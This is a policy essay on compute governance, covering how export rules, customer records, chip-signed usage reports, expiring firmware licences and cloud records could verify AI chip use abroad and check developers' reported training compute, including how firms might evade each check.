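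BIS maintains that the 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent already covered some rentals, because it applies whenever such an entity uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia seems to have had a similar test in mind. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that earlier in November the company told data centre operators to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass that test while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese firms, about 65 times what the new threshold allows.

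### What 12 million TPP can train

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold, or 334 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each.

Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second, whichever chips supply it. At 40% utilisation over a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

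7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is just under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double that figure, because halving the bit length doubles the operations the same TPP allows. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would take more than ten years, so one site below the threshold is of little use for frontier training.

The threshold applies to what one data centre, or one linked group of data centres, provides to covered companies, so a Chinese firm could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them crossing it. If the firm managed to train one model across all ten, it could reach nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. BIS could argue that the training run itself had linked the sites, but each provider would see only an ordinary customer using 750 chips and an internet connection.

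To match the rule, a feature would have to show how much computing power each customer gets, total it across providers, and identify the customer's real owner. Customer records, chip reports tied to a customer, and limits on linking chips together each do part of this.

### Customer records

The rule relies on records. BIS had already taken this approach in January 2026, when its H200 rule, published in the Federal Register, required recipients in China to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Data centres need contracts and bills anyway, so keeping the records adds little expense, and they show how many chips a customer rents no matter how the customer trains on them.

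But the operator that keeps the records also earns money from the rentals. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, shows how long it can take to check a doubtful customer. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, by which time Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

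Data from outside a site's rental records can expose the simpler kinds of false reporting. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). If a site has imported 20,000 chips and draws enough power to run them, but its rental records cover only 12,000, an inspector can ask about the other 8,000. This comparison would not catch a site that recorded all 20,000 under false customer names.

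Records are also poor at detecting split rentals unless somebody pools them. The ten providers in the earlier example could each keep perfect records, and nobody would see the total of 7,500 chips. Pooling would require a common customer number and a body that all ten report to. The rule would also have to change, because ten separate rentals of 750 chips may well be legal if the sites really are unlinked.

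### Chip reports tied to a tenant

Reports signed by the chips could make the records harder to falsify. An approved body would check who owns a customer, then issue the customer a digital certificate and a matching secret key. The customer would use that key to sign a request before starting a job. The chip would check the signature, count its operations during the job, and sign a report containing the customer's certificate number and the total. A verifier with reports from many data centres could then add up each customer's use.

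This would handle split rentals best of the three, since the same certificate number would appear at all ten providers. It would also stop an operator from billing a Chinese tenant for 700 chips while giving it 7,000, as long as the chips refuse jobs without a certificate and the verifier notices when chips stop reporting.

However, this requires a tally that the operator can't reset, and such tallies are still at the research stage. Customers would also have reason to object, because a record of who used how many chips, and when, could reveal a company's research plans. A verifier could reduce that risk by receiving only monthly totals, which are enough to check a threshold of this kind.

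Shell companies defeat the scheme at the first step. Suppose a Chinese firm sets up a company in Singapore with local directors, gets it a certificate, and logs in through it. The signatures and counts would all be correct, but the certificate would name the shell instead of the Chinese firm. The firm might not even need its own shell, since it could pay an independent Singapore company to train a model and hand over the result. The rule also covers that arrangement if the supplier has reason to know of it.

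### The "fixed set" and other limits on clusters

Limiting which chips can link to each other doesn't require identifying the customer. In their January 2024 RAND report, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. Before two chips open a fast link, each could check the other's signature against its list of permitted chips. Traffic to any chip outside the set would be too slow for training a large model. A buyer could still use a set for smaller jobs but couldn't combine many sets into a supercomputer.

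This makes shell companies much less useful. A Chinese firm with 20 shell companies could rent 20 groups, but in theory it would have no practical way to train one large model across them. The same is true of groups rented from different providers.

Low-bandwidth training is the main threat to this argument. Suppose two groups of 750 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model, and each group processes 4 million tokens (word fragments) before they combine results. At about six operations per parameter per token and 40% utilisation, that takes nearly six seconds. Each group then sends the other a 140-gigabyte update, at two bytes per parameter. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes 112 seconds, so the chips are idle about 95% of the time.

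If each group instead takes 500 such steps on its own before exchanging an update, it works for about 47 minutes and then waits for the same 112 seconds, so it is idle only about 4% of the time. To bring the idle time back to 95%, the chip designer would have to cut the link to 20 megabits a second. Text answers to customers would still fit through it, but loading the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 15 hours.

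This arithmetic somewhat overstates what an evader could achieve, because groups that rarely compare results may learn less from each operation. The cross-continental training runs that Ansari cites were also well short of the frontier. But designers fix the speed limit years before the chip wears out, and training methods could improve enough in that time to make a limit that is safe today useless.

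The fixed set also fits the November rule badly. The rule allows large clusters abroad for customers who aren't covered, and a US cloud company in Johor may need 10,000 linked chips for legal work. A Chinese firm, however, could rent 100 separate groups to run finished models for its users, which would exceed the 12 million TPP threshold without exceeding the cluster limit. Maintenance would also be a nuisance, because somebody would have to authorise each replacement, and a group of 750 chips would lose three or four a year at the 0.45% annual failure rate mentioned earlier.

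Cluster limits make more sense as a condition for small exports. Press reports in March 2026 described a draft US rule that would have made small shipments easier if the buyer's chips could not form clusters. The idea does not appear in the accounts of the November rule by WilmerHale, Holland & Knight or National Law Review, and section 744.24 allows no licence exceptions. BIS also formally abolished an older concession for small orders, which was part of the never-enforced AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence or any limit on clustering.

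### Finding the owner

A chip can identify the key that signed a job, but it can't determine who owns the company holding the key. That information is in share registers, loan agreements and records of bank transfers, some of them held in countries that don't readily share them. Better chips won't change this, so people will still have to verify ownership, which is the most important check in the rule.

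That check is more manageable because the business is currently concentrated. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the tracked overseas computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A small team of investigators could check the largest tenants at all three, starting with who pays the bills. The work appears worthwhile based on ChinaTalk's model, in which every additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would set back the growth of its frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The model leaves out stolen or copied AI models, and ChinaTalk regards the rule's actual reach as the largest unknown.

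If the three sites lost their Chinese tenants, the tenants could try to spread their computing across smaller sites. Keeping 100,000 H100s without a licence and without lying about ownership would take at least 133 unlinked data centres, each just below the threshold. A firm that hid behind shell companies could stay in a single building, so BIS would do better to fund ownership checks before new chip features.

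## Making smuggled chips stop working: licences that expire

Location checks and rental records produce evidence that somebody then has to act on. Avellar and Grunewald say their own methods detect violations but can't enforce the rules alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to the L.A. Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). Once those computers are in China, US officials can do very little, even if they know the address.

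An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and without it the chip stops or slows. It is meant to work even if the regulator doesn't know where the chip is, because the chip loses most of its value once the regulator stops renewing the licence. The idea is also called offline licensing, because the permission can be delivered to a chip that has no network connection.

### A licence check in firmware

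CNAS and RAND both described such licences in January 2024. That April, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. It works in five steps:

1. At start-up, secure boot checks that the chipmaker signed the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so an owner who swapped in another key would invalidate the chipmaker's signature.
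2. The chip looks for a licence, a small file holding the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs each file with its private key.
3. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the identity number is its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
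4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and only then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed, the licence lasts about six and a half days. A cycle count measures how long the chip has run but not what it computed, so it is enough for a rule that only needs the chip to be on or off.

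To renew, the owner sends the regulator a list of the chips' identity numbers, through a web portal or even by email, and gets back a signed file for each chip. The owner can store several files so that work isn't interrupted. Switching a chip off erases what remains on its meter but doesn't affect the unused files.

An owner might try to use a licence twice by restoring the chip's memory to an earlier state. The record of used licences therefore has to be kept in memory that can't be reversed, such as fuses that the chip can blow but never repair. Petrie guesses that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip had 100 fuses and used one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life, and longer if restarts also used up fuses. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number at every start and wait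 for the regulator to sign it. That prevents reuse, but an honest owner can't restart a chip without contacting the regulator.

Loading older firmware could also bypass the check, because the chipmaker signed that too. Rollback protection stores the lowest permitted firmware version in the same kind of one-way memory. Once the owner installs the licensing firmware and raises that minimum, the chip will no longer start with anything older, and it can sign a report to prove this. As with location checks, the update wouldn't reach chips already in China. If a release had a flaw, smugglers could also keep loading it onto any chip whose minimum version still permitted it.

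Nvidia's documentation lists secure boot and rollback protection among the H100's features, and Petrie concluded that firmware licensing could be ready within a year.

### How much computing the last licence allows

A licence has no effect until it runs out. Suppose smugglers divert 10,000 H100s, about as many as the figures in the Super Micro indictment imply, and each comes with unused licences for 30 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 40% utilisation, the chips can still perform

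10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU presumes systemic risk at that total. The amount is proportional to the number of chips and the days remaining.

| Running time left | What 10,000 H100s can still perform | Licences per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | About 1,800 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 260 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 60 |
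| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 20 |

The renewal period therefore sets the highest assurance level that a licence can offer. How short it needs to be depends on what the smuggler's customer wants the chips for. A company that wants a data centre would be unlikely to pay full price for a chip that works for only thirty days, which is less than 2% of a five-year working life, but a customer that wants to train one large model might.

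Petrie's licence limits cycles and carries no date, so an owner could also save up licence files for months before the chips disappear. The regulator can prevent this by requiring signed proof that a chip has used up its previous licence before issuing the next.

False applications are harder to stop. A front company in Malaysia could keep requesting licences for chips that are now in Shenzhen and forward the licence files there, and the regulator would keep signing them until it learned that the chips were gone. If the regulator took six months to find out, the 10,000 chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it refused a renewal, and about another 10²⁵ during their final 30-day licence. Cutting the renewal period to one day would reduce the total by only about a seventh, so short licences are worth the trouble only if the regulator finds out quickly that chips have been moved.

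*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests requiring new chips to securely attest to their location to function. The regulator would renew a chip's licence only after a timed reply showed that the chip was within range. A chip that never replied would stop working when its licence expired.

### Why the lock has to be stronger than a location check

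A licence is in one respect easier to protect than a location check, because the chip can check it without a secret key that a smuggler could copy. The chip needs only the regulator's public key, which can't be used to forge signatures.

But the smuggler can attack the lock by interfering with the meter, the memory or the circuit that halts the chip. The smuggler has physical access to the chip and as much time as the attack takes, and no inspector is likely to check for signs of tampering afterwards. One successful attack may also unlock the chip permanently, whereas the smuggler has to fool a location check repeatedly.

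Today's chips aren't built to resist such attacks, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that hardware security features take years to develop. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to hold back on security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that tightening it can delay the whole product, because the same chip has to run the computations and enforce the rules on them.

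Firmware licensing could still work against ordinary smugglers if each chip takes skilled labour to unlock. A workshop that unlocked 20 chips a day would need 500 days for 10,000 chips. A state could pay for many such workshops, or look for a single flaw that unlocks every chip of the same model.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single check with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and needs its own permission to keep working.

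A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authorising body. The body returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature against a public key hard-wired into the circuit, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops operating and the chip's results become useless.

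This also deals with hoarded licences. If someone unplugs a chip in Johor and ships it to Shenzhen, it arrives with no allowance, and an old licence won't match its new random numbers. The 30-day leak would remain only for chips that never lose power, such as those in a data centre whose approval the regulator has just withdrawn. A front company could still forward new requests.

The blocks take up little room. Most of a block is its signature checker, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a whole block has less than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

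Petrie's design aims to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. If each attempt succeeded 99.9% of the time and the attacker had to disable all 10,000 blocks, about one chip in 22,000 would still work afterwards. If disabling half were enough, about one in 150 would.

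That calculation holds only if the blocks fail independently. A mistake in their shared design, or a backdoor added at the factory, could let an attacker bypass all of them at once. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block in each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none, and would take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. These precautions matter more than the number of blocks if the adversary is a state with access to chip design or manufacturing.

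Petrie mainly considers an adversary a step below that, a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 per chip, at least twice the $36,000 to $50,000 that a smuggled chip was worth on the Action Fund's figures. For 100,000 chips, it is only $10,000 per chip, which could be a good investment. The lock therefore has to be harder to break as the stock of stolen chips grows.

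Owners of secure sites could worry that licence requests would leak information. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks, each with its own 128-bit random number, would produce 160 kilobytes. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a guard checking outgoing data couldn't easily tell whether a request also contained stolen information.

### The kill-switch objection

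Nvidia says that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. It gave its reasons in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about suspected backdoors. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* attributes the post to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

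Part of this doesn't apply to operating licences. The post is mainly about controls that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas a buyer would know about a licence before paying. The chip also doesn't need to obey any remote command, so a hacker would have no "off" signal to fake. Petrie made the blocks stop by default because nobody can reliably send such a signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The parking brake is a fairer comparison, because somebody other than the owner could stop the chip from working even if the buyer knew about the licence in advance.

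Nvidia is also right that the system would be an attractive target for sabotage. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorising body's private key, all the chips that depend on it would stop for good as their licences ran out. If an attacker stole the key, those chips could run indefinitely, and a public key wired into the circuit can't be replaced. Petrie suggests backups in several places, separate keys for separate batches of chips, and signatures from several independent bodies. If a licence needs signatures from any six of nine bodies, a thief needs six keys and a saboteur has to disable four signers. Requiring eight signatures would make theft harder but sabotage easier, because disabling two signers would be enough.

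Ordinary outages are easier to manage. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a week-long licence that keeps a hospital's computing running through a week without a connection also lets an owner whose approval has just ended keep using the chips for a week.

Slowing an expired chip instead of stopping it would reduce the damage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts every other job on the same system, and proposes gradual limits. In the RAND version of licensing, as Ansari describes it, an expired chip falls back to 1% of its performance, which still lets an honest owner run tests and save data. The regulator gives up very little, because 10,000 H100s at that speed would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

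Buyers' distrust has no comparable technical fix. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls tracking and remote disabling an enormous transfer of power to the United States. He compares the worry to European fears about the F-35 fighter, which has no kill switch but depends on American updates and maintenance. Ansari also considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because whoever holds the authority would have leverage over every country that uses the chips. The fear is about what could happen in the future. *Kill switch* (Sharma, 2026) finds no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. But that won't reassure a government deciding whether to run its hospitals or its army on licensed chips, because the licensing system doesn't exist yet.

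Several countries could share the power to sign licences, though Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. It would suit export controls badly. If other governments could approve a licence without the United States, they could keep chips running that it wanted stopped. A US veto would prevent this, but it would also let the United States stop buyers' chips, which is what they fear.

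No major player is currently pushing for licences that expire. The Chip Security Act can't serve as a basis for requiring kill switches, and the policy Nvidia announced in late 2026 covers only location tracking, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Expiring licences probably have the best chance in sales that the US government would otherwise refuse. CNAS suggests starting with early firmware licences on exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion. A buyer there may accept a chip that can expire if the alternative is no chip, but a buyer in Germany has no reason to, because they can get the same chip without a licence.

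## Checking reports of large training runs to a domestic regulator

A domestic regulator needs a way to check what AI developers report about their training runs. Several laws apply only to developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computation to train, and so far the developers measure that amount themselves. The regulator rarely needs chips that can shut themselves down, because it can fine the companies that own the chips.

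### What developers have to report

The EU AI Act comes closest to a reporting rule for training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document how much compute it used and provide the figure on request.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows it closely. The California law doesn't require developers to file a FLOP total. The total only determines which developers the law covers, so the main risk is that a company falsely claims the law doesn't apply to it.

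| Law | Threshold | What the developer reports | To whom | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Models over the line; serious incidents; computation used, on request | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
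| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | Training plans and safety test results; large computing clusters | Commerce Department | None in the order itself |

The revoked order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* notes. It also covered clusters with fast internal links and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size occupies a building with a large power connection, so the government could have checked that part of a report from outside.

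No such check exists for the training total. Regulators rely on developers' own figures for it, as Ansari found. The Commission can, however, demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to back these powers with fines. SB 53 provides for no routine audit of training records and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

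Congress could still change the American part of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the federal FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add audits, though these would cover AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's training compute threshold by the end of 2028. That should be few enough for a regulator to check each one individually, whereas an export agency can't do that for a million chips.

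### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 H100s.

That is about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs roughly $140 million.

The conversion from chip-hours to FLOP is open to dispute because it depends on the utilisation and chip speed assumed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the same 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. It assumes 34% utilisation, and its figures also imply a slower chip. A developer whose 69 million chip-hours ran at 42% utilisation would have used 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could claim 38% and report 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold.

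One simple way for a regulator to test a company's claim that a training run stayed below the reporting threshold is to check how many chip-hours it used, since no chip can exceed its peak speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs at least 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million in 8-bit, so a company that used fewer can't have reached that threshold.

The other test uses the sizes of the model and its training data. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer claimed 20 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its records showed 69 million chip-hours, its chips would have run at only 24% of their peak speed. The regulator could then ask why a company would waste so much expensive hardware. This test wouldn't catch the developer who reported 38% instead of 42%, because both numbers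 are plausible.

### The company that might under-report

The adversary here is a company with a known address, bank accounts, employees and outside accountants. The best-known developers have less to gain from lying, because they couldn't plausibly claim to be below 10²⁶ operations, and a single model above that threshold is enough to bring a developer under SB 53. The temptation is greatest for a firm near the threshold, or for one with a model it would prefer not to disclose.

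The EU's fines are large enough that they could deter a company from lying. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, more than four times what the example run cost. California's $1 million fine is less than 1% of the run's cost, so it wouldn't deter a company by itself. The larger risk for a company in California is probably that the lie becomes public and leads customers, investors and prosecutors to question its other statements.

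Employees are the most likely source of such a leak. If 200 people know about a run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting its concealment in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 87%. If only five people know that somebody changed a utilisation figure, the chance is about 5%. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a hidden run than a falsified utilisation figure.

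The law doesn't protect all of these people equally. SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out a data-centre engineer, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations to the government. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act.

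Evidence from hardware is useful if it makes a false report likely to contradict some other record. It doesn't have to prove the exact total of compute used, because fines and the risk that employees will expose a false report already provide most of the deterrence.

### Records that cloud companies already keep

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could supply much of this evidence without seeing a customer's code or data. They interviewed six commercial providers and read several companies' privacy policies. Providers bill by chip type and hours of use, and customers can hardly alter the billing records. Providers also monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep their clusters running, and some record how busy each chip is.

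A cloud provider can estimate a customer's computation in two ways. The theoretical estimate multiplies the rented chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. The empirical estimate uses measured utilisation instead, which would expose a developer who reported 38% utilisation when the true figure was 42%. Both estimates are upper limits on the computation used for any single model, because the customer may have used the chips for several jobs.

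*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require AI cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. In the version Ansari describes, providers would also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. For example, 35 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation is about half of 10²⁶ FLOP.

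A cloud provider that has invested billions in an AI developer might be reluctant to report that developer to the regulator. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. As with rentals abroad, monthly chip-hour totals signed by the chips would make the records harder to falsify. Ansari suggests that repurposing the counters already in chips would be adequate for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, although these counters are the weakest of the available designs against an attacker.

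A regulator can learn much more from signed chip-hour totals about a mid-sized developer than about a very large one. A company with 200,000 H100s can perform nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. An accurate total of its chip-hours would be consistent with one large training run, six runs just over the reporting threshold, or no training at all. Distinguishing these cases requires information about what the chips were doing.

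### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a cluster is running from outward signs. A large training run in 2024 would typically have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A cluster serving a finished model to customers instead has a load that rises and falls with demand, and text flows in and out all day.

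Heim and colleagues cite a 95% accuracy result from Weiss and colleagues (2022), which Ansari repeats as accuracy in "identifying AI training". The underlying data don't support that description. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs from a single MIT cluster, whose machines had two older Nvidia V100 chips each. The researchers ran the jobs themselves, and all of them trained AI models. A classifier therefore had to tell different neural networks apart, such as an image model from a language model, but did not have to distinguish training from other work, such as weather forecasting or running trained models for customers.

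The challenge's task may well be harder than a regulator's. In its standard datasets, a classifier has to identify which of 26 kinds of network a job uses from about a minute of readings from seven sensors. The best of Tang and colleagues' simpler methods scored 93% on a minute from the middle of each job but only about 83% on the first minute, when different jobs may be doing the same routine loading. A regulator could watch for weeks and would only need to know whether the job was training. But nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything, and Ansari finds no systematic test of classifiers against deliberate evasion.

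Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which were reportable training runs, a classifier that erred 5% of the time in each direction would flag 19 of those runs and 49 other jobs. Heim and colleagues worry that this error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. The rate seems tolerable if a flag only leads to a phone call, since the regulator would have 68 cases a year to look into.

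In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) identify training jobs using limits on total operations, operations per second, and traffic between machines, rather than a complex classifier. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds just one counts as potential training and is examined further. Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise training only by adding activity, such as fake customer traffic, which doesn't reduce the number of operations the training needs.

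### Splitting the run

A developer could try to keep each job below the limits. Ansari cites a RAND model in which somebody hides the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. On H100s at 40% utilisation, each job would need only 29 chips for ten days.

The AI Act counts the cumulative computation behind a model, so splitting a training run across providers doesn't change the developer's legal position. It only hides the total from each provider, and how well it hides it depends on whether the pieces run one after another or at the same time.

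Suppose a developer trains for ten days at each of ten cloud companies, carrying the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider sees a job of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the state threshold. But each also sees 29,000 H100s running at once, so a limit on computing speed would flag the run at the first provider. Seferis and Fist would set that limit low enough that a frontier run below it takes three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be roughly 2,600 H100s. Plenty of companies rent that many for other purposes, so it would also flag a lot of honest customers.

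Running the pieces at the same time hides the run better. If the developer split the example run evenly among 58 providers, each would see about 500 H100s in use for 100 days. Each piece would still use 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the 10²⁴ that Seferis and Fist suggest as the limit for a single job. Providers could then pool their records to add up the pieces, as with split rentals abroad, and check whether the pieces regularly exchange data.

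Seferis and Fist acknowledge that a developer could defeat this by training the pieces almost independently, so that hardly any data passes between them. Their assumption that fewer than ten providers matter may be another weakness. It holds for companies that can host a whole frontier run, but far more companies can rent out 500 chips, and all of them would have to join the pool. Seferis and Fist also haven't tried the method on real cloud records.

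However, if a known company signed 58 rental contracts, the invoices for each would pass through its accounts department, and somebody would have to explain to the auditors why it was buying the same service from so many suppliers.

### Distillation and gains after training

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer that trains a "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled "student" that falls below it.

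Hardware records would show the teacher's training like that of any other large run. Whether it counts is a legal question. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, whether or not they released it. The EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they might not cover a teacher kept in-house. The AI Act's preamble counts computation spent on generating synthetic data, but this adds little. At two operations per parameter per token, generating a trillion tokens with a 500-billion-parameter teacher takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the compute used to train the teacher.

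A developer can also distil another company's model by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers. CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of doing this. The copying developer's chip records would be accurate but would show only a small run, because the compute-intensive training happened on the other company's chips.

Models can also improve after the main training run. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Letting a finished model spend longer on each answer adds nothing to the training total. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, whereas *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main run so that developers don't have to measure again after every adjustment. The narrower count is easier to check, but it leaves out reinforcement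 learning, in which a model is trained on the results of its own attempts at tasks. That stage can be large, and a classifier may also misidentify it because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for customers.

The threshold also becomes outdated. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²⁵, the EU's lower threshold, in a little over two years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives better hardware and the spread of knowledge as further reasons why copying a demonstrated ability gets cheaper. More accurate counting can't fix this, so legislators would have to lower the threshold or test what models can do.

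### Whether regulators need new chips

Ansari thinks domestic reporting rules can work with existing tools. The taxonomy rates cloud records, workload classification and customer identity checks as strong fits for domestic regulation, and rates counters built into chips lower. A regulator with legal powers can also order the company to hand over its training logs, which a foreign inspector cannot do.

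Many of the largest developers run their own data centres, where no outside company keeps the records. Heim and colleagues would treat such a developer as its own cloud provider, with the same duties as any other provider. That closes the legal gap, but the regulator would still be relying on figures the developer reports about itself.

Companies other than the data centre's owner hold some relevant records. The chipmaker has invoices for the chips. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the example run would use around 36 megawatts for 100 days, and the electricity company would bill for about 87 gigawatt-hours before cooling. These records make it very hard to hide a data centre, but they don't show how the owner divided its chips between training and other work. Ansari found no published study of how often other computing is mistaken for AI training on the basis of power readings.

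Hardware could fill this gap if chips signed reports on individual jobs. O'Gara and colleagues add that knowing which chips were connected for a run would help verify claims about its size. Companies will want strict limits on what such reports contain. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, would allow checks on whether a training run passed a threshold, but not on the data it used. They expect resistance even to that, citing Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone in 2016. The FBI paid someone else to unlock it before a court could decide whether Apple had to comply.

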